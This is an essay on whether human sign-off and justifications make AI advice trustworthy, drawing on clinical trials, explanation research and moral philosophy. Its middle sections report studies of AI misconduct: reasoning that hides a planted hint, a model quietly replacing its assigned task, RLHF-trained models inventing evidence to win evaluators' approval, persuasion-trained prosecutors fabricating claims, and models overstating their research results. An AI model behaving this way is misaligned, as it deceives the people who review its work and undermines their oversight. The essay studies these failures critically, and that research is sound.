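The two objections reinforce each other. A hospital could buy a system that gives only "2 grams, confidence 94%", require physicians to approve every dose, and tell its regulator that a qualified human is in control. If a patient then has a seizure, the record contains the signature of a physician who was responsible for the dose but didn't have the information she needed to judge it. The documented approval protects the hospital more than it protects her or the patient.

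A reviewer may also introduce errors. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of its ten errors fixes five decisions, but if she also overrules one in ten of its correct recommendations, she makes nine correct decisions wrong. If the system is right in 99 of 100 cases, she can fix at most one decision, and at the same rate of overruling she makes about ten wrong.

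Some medical studies have found that doctors using AI do no better than the AI alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

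Reviewers may also overrule AI advice selectively. In *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked 1,509 people to make decisions about the jobs of Dutch school teachers. When other evidence contradicted the advice, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer who is supposed to catch an algorithm's prejudice may therefore approve its prejudiced recommendations if she shares that prejudice.

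### When review does work

Defenders of human review can point to much larger trials. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening, and the reading workload fell by 44%. It did not cause more false alarms, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a possible precursor of cancer in 54.8% of patients with AI prompts, up from 40.4% without them.

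Sánchez's explanation is that these tasks are narrow and the advice is easy to check. The program marks a spot and the physician looks at it. An open-ended diagnosis, however, is presented as a conclusion in fluent language, and checking it takes much the same thinking as reaching it alone. He calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly, but it is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument and with the results on mazes.

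These trials show that AI can help physicians, but they don't show whether a physician's sign-off makes the AI safer. They compared physicians using AI with physicians working without it, and testing sign-off would also require a group in which the AI decided alone. The best support for sign-off is still the five tests in which people with checkable explanations did better than both the AI alone and their own unaided work.

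Human review can also be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, if it catches the dangerous errors. A physician who wrongly delays nine harmless prescriptions but stops one fatal dose has helped her patients overall. This works best if the hospital tells her which errors to look for and doesn't have her review routine cases.

Reviewers also need to form their own judgment, but it is hard to know when they should do so. Sánchez recommends that physicians think of possible diagnoses before they consult the system and then look into any disagreement. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions helped when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both could be right, since someone who has already made up her mind is probably harder to mislead and harder to help. The better order would then depend on whether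 the system or the physician is right more often.

People who review AI advice may lose the skill to do it well. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. They found possible cancer precursors in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months afterwards. Different patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. If the cause is lost skill, signing off on AI advice gradually erodes the skill needed to review it, as Elish feared for pilots.

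Even an excellent reviewer sees only her own cases, and a physician who gets one false alarm from a program can't tell from it how often the program is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false.

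The problem grows when AI agents carry out long tasks instead of recommending one action, because a single approval at the end would come after the agent had made most of the choices. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that such agents need more than a human in the loop, and discuss monitoring and steering their work as it happens and auditing it afterwards.

Green proposes instead that the institution justify its use of the algorithm before any individual has to supervise it. The institution would have to show why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as the policy claims. For the antibiotic system, the hospital would have to test whether its own physicians notice a wrong dose in the time they normally have, with the information the screen normally shows.

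The hospital would also have to keep monitoring the system after adopting it. Sánchez cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that physicians should record a reason, other than the system's output itself, for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A physician who writes "fast clearance on this morning's test" can show that reason to a review panel. If many of her colleagues record the same reason for overruling the system, the hospital can find out that the system has been missing fast clearance.

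## Can a convincing justification be produced for a wrong decision?

A physician who writes "fast clearance on this morning's test" beside a dose gives her hospital something to check. But the entry would look the same whether she read the test and then chose 2 grams, or chose 2 grams and then searched the chart for support. Searching afterwards can justify a wrong dose, because a long chart often contains something in favour of both the right dose and a wrong one.

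### Who wants the mistake found?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings by what the explainer wants. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the system to work well. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants dermatologists to notice the software's mistakes, so it has good reason to choose the most revealing explanation. In an adversarial setting, the explainer wants the decision to stand. A bank that has to explain why it refused an application knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.

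Reasons given to help find errors can later be used to defend a decision. When an AI system that recommends antibiotics shows a physician its reasons before she signs the prescription, both she and the hospital want errors found. If the patient then has a seizure and his family sues, the hospital may show a court the same reasons to win the case.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations added after a decision fail in adversarial settings because a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation. When a bank uses a model to assess an applicant, programs can estimate how much each fact about the applicant counted, or search for a change that would have reversed the decision. There are many reasonable ways to do either, and they produce different explanations. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the group of people it compares the applicant with, and even the model.

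The same decision can be explained in different ways. In one test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, yet a standard method gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In a set of German loan data with 20 facts about each applicant, every applicant had more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision, so a bank could truthfully cite whichever was least embarrassing.

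This shows what a bank could do but doesn't establish that banks do it. Bordt and colleagues also focus on models that work from tables of data rather than on language models. They advise testing a system's decisions directly and forbidding opaque models where nobody should have so much discretion.

Good intentions don't fully solve the problem. Jessica, a researcher who writes on a Columbia University statistics blog, described a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors. In Jessica's account, von Luxburg said that even in cooperative settings, explanation methods with mathematical guarantees mostly work for models so simple that they hardly need explaining.

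### A reason for either answer

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how well a determined explainer could justify decisions. They used records of 6,172 people in Florida whom COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, had scored for risk of reoffending. They treated 4,937 as a public record of past cases and the other 1,235 as new defendants, each to be given a decision of "high risk" or "low risk" and a reason for it.

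A reason had to pass three tests:

- It was simple, mentioning at most two facts about the defendant (three in a second version).
- It was verifiable, meaning that in the public record, people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than average.
- It was relevant, so the facts had to fit the defendant and point towards the decision.

The facts came from the defendant's criminal record and current charge. Race, age and sex were excluded because an official who cited them would be in trouble.

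The explainer's program then tried every combination of facts and kept all those that passed. With so many attempts, some combinations can pass by luck. If each of 20 meaningless comparisons has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Statisticians normally correct for the number of attempts, but Zhou and Joachims deliberately did not, because a defendant who receives one reason can't know how many the official tried.

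An official can convincingly justify a wrong decision even without luck. Imagine a defendant with no earlier convictions who is charged with car theft. People without convictions may reoffend less than average, while people charged with car theft may reoffend more. The official could then use a true statement to defend either releasing or detaining the defendant.

With up to three facts per reason, 850 of the 1,235 defendants (69%) had usable reasons for both decisions. Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four systems, including one that ranked defendants by race:

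| What the system's decisions followed | Decisions with a usable reason | Match across cases, race not allowed in reasons | Match across cases, race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS's own predictions | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| The defendant's race | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Whether the defendant really reoffended | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
| Chance | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

So a racist system could justify nearly as many decisions as a perfect one. (No real defendants took part. Zhou and Joachims assumed that people would be satisfied with a reason that passed the three tests.)

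The three tests limited the abuse only slightly, leaving about 12% of the race-based decisions without a usable reason. Letting a reason mention three facts instead of two made almost no difference. The ban on citing race helped the racist system, because every reason the system gave looked innocent.

Comparing cases worked better, but only when the auditors supplied the reasons. For the third column of the table, Zhou and Joachims took the official reason given to each defendant, found every other defendant it fitted, and calculated the share who had received the same decision. The racist system scored 62% and the perfect one 67%. An auditor who saw only the 62% could not tell whether officials were hiding something or had just kept their reasons simple. When auditors supplied their own reasons and allowed them to include race, the racist system's score rose to 92% and the others hardly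 changed.

That check requires only the facts and decisions from a large number of cases, not an official explanation. The Austrian customer CK was entitled to an explanation of why she was refused, but a consumer group with a few thousand of the company's decisions could learn much more about whether the company's reasons were real.

### "Insincere-by-design"

Some lawyers object to after-the-fact reasons, even accurate and acceptable ones. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023), a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason, without knowing whether it mattered to the judge. The clerk could have found just as good a pattern if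 everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt.

According to Babic and Cohen, the leading explanation programs work like the clerk. They take a complicated model's decision and fit a simple rule that gives the same result in that case. Babic and Cohen call these explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't think an algorithm has intentions.

Their main complaint is that people plan around the reasons they hear. The prisoner may spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference. In another of their examples, the simple rule leads a law school applicant with a very high test score to conclude that a grade average of 3.0 will get her in, but the real model requires 3.4.

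Gillian Hadfield has defended giving reasons that may not be the ones that produced the decision. She argues that people who question a decision want to know whether it follows the community's rules. If an applicant's credit score is too low, a bank can justify refusing her by saying so, whether or not its model relied on the score. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen had made a related point about judges, arguing that the law rarely requires the reasons they state to be the reasons they decided as they did.

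Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never counts it against white defendants. The judge gives an acceptable reason for each sentence, but the pattern is still racist.

This reply works against reasons applied selectively, but not against every reason found afterwards. The applicant's low credit score justifies the refusal if the bank refuses everyone with a score that low, even if its staff thought of the score late. If the bank lends to other people with the same score, she has a good complaint. So a third party should ask whether the decision maker applies the reason to everyone it fits. An applicant who wants to know what to change for next time still needs the actual reason.

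Babic and Cohen also suggest something more honest for the clerk to say, which is that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that several grounds would support the decision, including the missing diploma. In their 2026 paper with Savulescu, which defends justifiable decisions that nobody can explain, they seem to have moved closer to Hadfield. (Whether people are owed the actual reasons is a further moral question.)

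### Slipping a model the answer

Researchers can test how faithful a language model's written reasoning is by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the reasoning includes it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that an expert prefers C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. The model's score is the share of these switches in which it acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning.

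*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a reliable sign of care.

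Those two models are now old. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Scores also depended on how the answers were classified, with three methods giving rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers.

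These models write out their working before giving a separate answer, and users often see less than the researchers do. Young searched for key words and found that the working mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did only about 28.6% of the time. These figures are rough because a word search can't tell whether the model relied on the hint or dismissed it, but the gap is very large.

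Suppose the physician types, "I'm inclined to give 1 gram. Do you agree?" The model might agree because she suggested that dose, but cite the hospital guideline as its reason. She might then mistake a repetition of her own hunch for a second opinion. She could check whether the model was just agreeing with her by asking again without mentioning a dose.

The score covers only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, so Claude's 25% doesn't imply that three quarters of all its reasoning was unfaithful. A low score also doesn't mean the answers are wrong. Young cites other researchers who think written reasoning can still help people monitor a model even if it leaves things out.

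Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions an experiment on models' internal activity, which found that they settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models took illogical shortcuts to answers without admitting it. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own work in a separate conversation, it marked a step as illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a shortcut. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also marked a step as illogical in 40 of the other 56 questions, so it may simply mark steps as illogical too readily.

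A model can also give a respectable reason for not doing its assigned task. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were told to stay faithful to sources, including some they tended to resist. With those sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's written reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its reasoning mostly didn't mention the departure. Claude's reasoning looks more responsible, but a review panel that saw it without the original instruction would not know that the model had replaced the assigned task with another.

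### Rewarding whatever convinces people

One common way to train a language model is to have people rate its answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve of 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If the model learns to be right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If it is still right only half the time but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve of half of them, approval rises to 65%. Training on rater approval rewards both changes, and on hard questions the second may be much easier to learn.

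*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program it wrote. Both groups saw work from before and after the model's training without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
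|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved of their work more often. On the first reading task, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they spent as much time as before. The trained models invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

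The reading results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. When they reran one setting with these problems fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they still think the danger is real.

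Their criticism is a reason to doubt that the experiment represents normal training, where developers try to give the rater enough information. For the same reason, the experiment better represents the position of a third party who can't see the evidence, such as a patient's family, who hear the physician's argument but don't have the chart. If developers rewarded a system for satisfying families, they would recreate the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found.

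*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which small language models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, such as the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. The prosecutor received a list of the evidence and had three turns to convince an AI juror. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of convicting rose.

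With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the smaller model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to go with larger gains, but the models were rewarded in the same way for fabrications. The trained models also became worse at identifying their own inventions when researchers asked, so asking a model whether its claims are true is a poor safeguard.

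The juror was an AI model, and the same model counted the fabrications, so the experiment doesn't show that a human jury would be fooled. It does show how quickly a system can learn to invent evidence when nothing in the reward discourages it. (Some training methods aim to make errors easier to spot instead.)

Models already oversell their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could correct the claims because it could measure the gain. The test doesn't show why the models exaggerated, so it isn't evidence that training on approval was the cause.

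### When is acceptance evidence?

An accepted justification is evidence that a decision was right only if wrong decisions are harder to justify. Let a be the share of right decisions for which the decision maker can produce an acceptable justification, and b the share of wrong ones. Then

right : wrong among justified decisions = (right : wrong among all decisions) × a/b.

If a and b are equal, hearing a good justification should not change anyone's mind.

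Zhou and Joachims' results allow a rough estimate of how often right and wrong decisions come with a usable reason. The perfect system made only right decisions, and 91.7% of them had a usable reason. If all its decisions were reversed, every one would be wrong, and 77.1% would still have a usable reason. At these rates, if 80 of 100 decisions are right, about 73 right decisions and 15 wrong ones will have a usable reason. A defendant who receives one should therefore raise his confidence in the decision from 80% to only 83%. If just 10% of wrong decisions had a usable reason, his confidence should rise to 97%.

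An accepted justification can favor the wrong decision. For accident victims whose kidneys clear the antibiotic unusually fast, the guideline makes the wrong dose easier to defend than the right one.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps separate right answers from wrong ones. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested whether AI models would give up an answer when a user objected to it. The models gave up right answers less often than wrong ones, whatever form the objection took. Fuller reasoning made both correct and incorrect objections more persuasive, but it also widened the gap between them. The most persuasive wording had one of the smallest gaps, at 17.1 points.

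The size of b depends largely on what the third party can see. A review panel that reads only the test result the physician cites can't tell whether she ignored three others. If the panel can read the whole chart and check what she gave other patients with the same result, she will find it much harder to defend a wrong dose with a reason she picked afterwards.

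## Do people deserve reasons even when the advice is accurate?

Much of the case for giving reasons is practical, because reasons help somebody catch a mistake. Suppose the hospital's antibiotic system were so reliable that there was almost nothing left to catch. It recommends 2 grams for the accident victim, he recovers, and he asks why his dose was double the usual one. Philosophers disagree about whether he deserves a better answer than "the system is nearly always right". (His legal rights are a separate matter.)

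### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London gave the best-known defence of putting accuracy first. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They were right to prescribe both, because patients got better. But relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because they had a convincing theory of how the disease spread. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong.

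London concludes that testing matters more than explanation wherever people know little about causes, which includes much of medicine. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because its staff understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed. He still wants hospitals to test a system on each specific task, compare it with what physicians do without it, and use it only for those tasks.

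A well-known program shows why that last condition matters. It learned from old hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true because hospitals sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs a bed. That seems fair, but researchers spotted the danger because a simpler program, trained on the same records, had expressed the pattern as a rule they could read.

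Other philosophers argue that a reliable method is all the justification anyone needs. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes Durán and Jongsma's version of this view, in which a physician is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose if it comes from a reliable system. Their standard of reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail it however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think faces reveal criminality. Buijsman compares this view with John Rawls's account of trials, in which a verdict is justified because it came from a just procedure, meaning one that convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

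Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems surpass medical practitioners, practitioners will have at least a provisional professional duty to match their verdicts to the AI's.

### The cost of half-measures

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the track-record argument for complete deference. Suppose a physician picks the better of two doses 70% of the time, an AI system picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions they disagree about 34 times, and the system is right in 27 of those. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 decisions right. If she instead follows her own judgment in half of the disagreements, she gets only 80 right.

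Lange himself doesn't accept complete deference. He thinks people should keep considering their own reasons and reconsider when the question lies outside what the system has been tested on, when the system shows bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something the system probably didn't take into account. Suppose the physician knows such a fact in 8 of the 34 disagreements and is right in 6 of those. If she follows her own judgment in those 8 cases and defers in the rest, her score rises from 90 to 94. But to know that the system missed something, she needs some idea of what it considered, so reasons are useful to her even if she cares only about accuracy.

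Buijsman adds that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job candidates. Recruiters helped by an 85% accurate system did worse than those helped by a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. But he concedes that this objection fails if a system nobody can explain still leads to better results overall. Any remaining argument for giving people reasons would then have to be moral.

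London's examples don't settle the moral question, because they concern explanations of how a drug works. A physician who prescribed aspirin in 1950 couldn't explain how it worked, but she could justify the prescription by telling her patient that aspirin relieved headaches in people like him and might upset his stomach. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that run them. Their paper defends justification, so they and London agree about explanations more than the usual framing of the debate suggests.

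### Accurate at what?

Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor would choose chemotherapy, but his AI system recommends palliative care, which focuses on comfort. The system has a better record than doctors at maximising quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The doctor can't tell Alice why the system recommended palliative care, but he passes on the advice because of that record.

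Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, use this invented case to show that accurate advice may not suit the person who receives it. If the system recommended palliative care because it predicted that Alice would die before the birth even with chemotherapy, or would find the treatment unbearable, the advice may well suit her. But it may instead have given six hard months little weight because it had no information about what they meant to her. Alice can't tell which explanation is true unless she gets a reason for the advice.

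Their argument has two premises. A treatment is right for a patient only if it fits her values, and she is entitled to understand why it does. The first is widely accepted in medicine. To support the second, they imagine a doctor who says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and then picks the treatment that is best for her. The patient has good evidence that he is right, yet he has taken over a decision that belongs to her. They think an AI recommendation without reasons brings back the same paternalism.

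The example is persuasive, but the doctor may seem wrong because nobody asked him to choose. If the patient had told him she was exhausted and wanted him to decide, few people would call him authoritarian. So patients may have a right to reasons, but they can probably waive it.

A developer could ask patients about their values in advance and feed the answers to the system. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a complete questionnaire would be endless and people's wishes change. (A patient who didn't want six more months may feel differently when her daughter turns out to be pregnant.)

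One proposal is to add a second program that writes an argument for whatever the first one recommends. The doctor checks the medical facts, and the patient checks whether the argument fits what she cares about. Alice might read that chemotherapy would add only six months and moderately reduce her quality of life. She replies that six months is exactly what she wants, so she and her doctor choose chemotherapy. This division of labour is sensible because Alice couldn't spot a misread scan but knows best how much the six months matter to her.

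### Who is owed what?

Babic and colleagues want a broader kind of justification, an acceptable moral case for how a system distributes expected benefits and harms among people. They imagine 100 people waiting for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Fully explaining how the system calculated his position would not help him. Somebody would have to show that the order is fair, which looks very hard, unless perhaps the places came from a lottery.

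| | What makes the advice acceptable | Must the person affected understand it? | May a machine write the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Tested accuracy on the task | No | Reasons are optional |
| Babic and colleagues | Good moral reasons for who benefits and who is harmed | Not how it works, but the justification should be accessible | In general, no |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Fit with the patient's values | Yes, why it fits | Yes, if doctor and patient check them |

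Savulescu co-wrote both papers that defend justification, though they disagree about machine-written reasons. The disagreement matters for language models, which can write such reasons in seconds. Babic and colleagues fear that a system trained on public opinion would learn what most people approve of, which in many places once included slavery. Muralidharan and colleagues can reply that the machine only drafts the argument, but an ill and frightened patient might not read a draft very critically.

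Babic and colleagues also leave open when people have a right to reasons. They wouldn't demand a justification for each split-second financial trade, but they think people have a strong claim to one when a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a discussion of policy in Singapore, similarly suggests that regulators could judge medical AI by its justifiability when nobody can explain it.

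Two of the three philosophers who invented Alice went further in 2026, arguing that once advice comes with a justification, nobody needs to know how the system works. They say a prisoner denied parole would not be satisfied to hear that a very reliable psychiatrist predicts she will reoffend. She would want to know how she could still be dangerous. They also imagine two systems, one that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, and another that is right 80% of the time and can give them. In their view, people should follow the second system if its reasons include a decisive fact that the first missed.

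They admit that people sometimes fall for bad arguments, but they expect any defence of a wrong decision to contain an error of fact or reasoning that an expert can catch. This is too hopeful because, as Zhou and Joachims found, true facts can often support either decision, and what a defence leaves out is hard to notice.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

Hal, another invented cancer patient, learns that the system recommended palliative care partly because he plays badminton, which happened to be correlated with palliative care in its training data. This sounds absurd, and he may want to refuse. But he also has a good reason to accept, since he loves food and chemotherapy would probably give him mouth sores and take away his appetite. Muralidharan and colleagues think it would be irrational for him to reject good advice because a machine reached it in a silly way. They compare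 his case to the campaign to abolish slavery, where some supporters' bad reasons did not weaken the good ones. They even say that doctors may keep such irrelevant information from a patient if it would put him off the advice.

Hal may not need to know about the badminton, provided his doctor has confirmed the side effects independently. But the hospital does, because if its system relies on a coincidence, the next badminton player may get palliative care when he should have chemotherapy.

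Lawyers have a similar dispute about public officials. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue that when an official justifies a decision under administrative law, only the quality of the reasons matters. An official who refuses a permit has to show that the law supports the refusal, whatever her motives were. The reasons belong to the institution, and another official could give them. People also tend to make up explanations for their own behaviour, so Slosser and Olsen doubt that asking about motives would reveal much.

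They are answering Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argued in 2023 that administrative law is concerned with the considerations an official actually took into account. On that view, humans aren't black boxes the way AI systems are, because we routinely ask people for their reasons, accept their answers and judge their decisions accordingly.

Some of this disagreement goes away if we look at what the official claims. "I refused your permit because the road is too narrow" is a statement about how she decided. If she never thought about the road, it is false, even if the road really is too narrow. "The refusal was correct, because the road is too narrow" can be true even if she only measured the road after refusing the permit. A reason that played no part in the decision misleads people only when someone presents it as one that did. Language models can easily present a reason this way, because "I recommended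 this because" is a natural way to begin a sentence.

How much the difference matters depends on who is asking. The permit applicant mostly wants the law applied correctly, so a good reason found afterward may be all she needs. Friends and relatives often want to know the motive too. Babic and colleagues give the example of a child who throws a rock at a window. His parents want to hear why he thought it was acceptable, not how he moved his arm. This is true, but they would also want to know whether he was angry or had been aiming at a tree.

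### "Why am I the oldest in my class?"

No court or employer reviews most family decisions, but children ask about them later. Suppose a mother asks an AI system whether her daughter, who turns five in August, should start school in September or wait a year. The system recommends waiting, which is in fact best for the girl, and the mother follows the advice without learning the reasons for it. Nine years later, the girl asks why she is older than everyone else in her class.

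Nothing the mother says now can change when her daughter started school. This removes most of the practical arguments for giving reasons. Buijsman cites Kate Vredenburgh, who bases a right to explanations on people's need to find their way through systems of rules and to have mistakes put right. The girl can do neither here. Babic and colleagues list several other purposes of justification. It can act as a check on power, it can make people stop and think, and it can show respect for someone whom a decision has affected. The last of these survives even when the decision was correct and is long past. (They also mention a worse use, which is to keep people quiet.)

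T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to work out what the mother owed her. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each affected person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to many people can't simply be added up to outweigh a serious burden on one.

One possible principle is that parents may follow a reliable system's advice about their child without knowing the reasons. A child could hardly object to this when the advice is about the dose of an antibiotic. If parents had to understand the pharmacology first, children would be sicker, especially those whose parents had little education. Deciding when a child should start school is different, because the best choice depends on how one weighs a happy year at home against losing friends from nursery or starting work a year later.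 The girl could reasonably object to a principle that let her mother leave that weighing to a system without even asking what it was designed to maximise. She would have much less reason to object if her mother had taken the facts from the system and done the weighing herself.

Scanlon's theory requires principles that the girl could not reasonably reject, but it doesn't require a conversation with her. At fourteen, she may reject her mother's reasons unreasonably. In the terms used for the antibiotic case, Scanlon supports sound reasons rather than accepted ones. His theory also allows a mother to choose well and never explain herself. We need a different argument to show that she should be able to explain.

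### Borrowed moral knowledge

In a 2009 example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor begins to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. She doesn't think about it further, but asks a friend who is usually right about such things, and the friend tells her it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out what would follow if the facts were different. These abilities help her act well in new situations, do the right thing for the right reasons, and justify herself to others. Eleanor lacks this understanding, so if anyone asks why she stopped eating meat, she can only say that her friend told her it was wrong.

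The mother has the same problem. Suppose her son also has an August birthday, but loves crowds and already reads. If she knows only that the system recommended that his sister wait, she can't tell whether he should wait too. She could ask the system about him, and it might well be right again. But she still couldn't tell her daughter what about her made waiting a good idea, which is presumably what the girl wants to know.

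Hills's argument applies only to the moral part of the decision. Whether children with late birthdays read better if they start school later is a factual question, and hardly anyone thinks parents have to work that out for themselves. Much of what people call moral advice mixes moral and factual questions.

Defenders of moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word, think Hills asks too much. Karen Jones described a man called Peter who is bad at noticing sexism and racism and shares a house with women who are much better at it. If he insists on seeing for himself before he believes them, he will probably treat somebody badly. Paulina Sliwa has argued that people often ask for moral advice because they care about doing the right thing, so acting on that advice is not second-rate.

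David Enoch's version is perhaps the hardest to answer. If I ignore a more reliable adviser to reach my own view, I put other people at greater risk of being wronged. They could fairly complain that I had put my own moral growth ahead of their interests. If the mother had trusted her own judgment and chosen wrongly, her daughter could make the same complaint, and the mother's understanding of her own reasons would do little to answer it.

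Enoch seems right about cases in which people have to choose between a better decision and a better understanding. The mother didn't have to choose, because she had months before school started and could have asked the system as many questions as she liked. Hills objects to mature adults who could think about a question but simply defer, not to people who think advice through before acting on it. The mother could have asked for the best case for starting in September and the best case for waiting, and compared both with what she knew about her daughter. If she still couldn't decide, she could have followed the recommendation and later given a true and reasonable answer: "I wasn't sure, so I relied on advice I had good grounds to trust, and this is what I've come to think was right about it."

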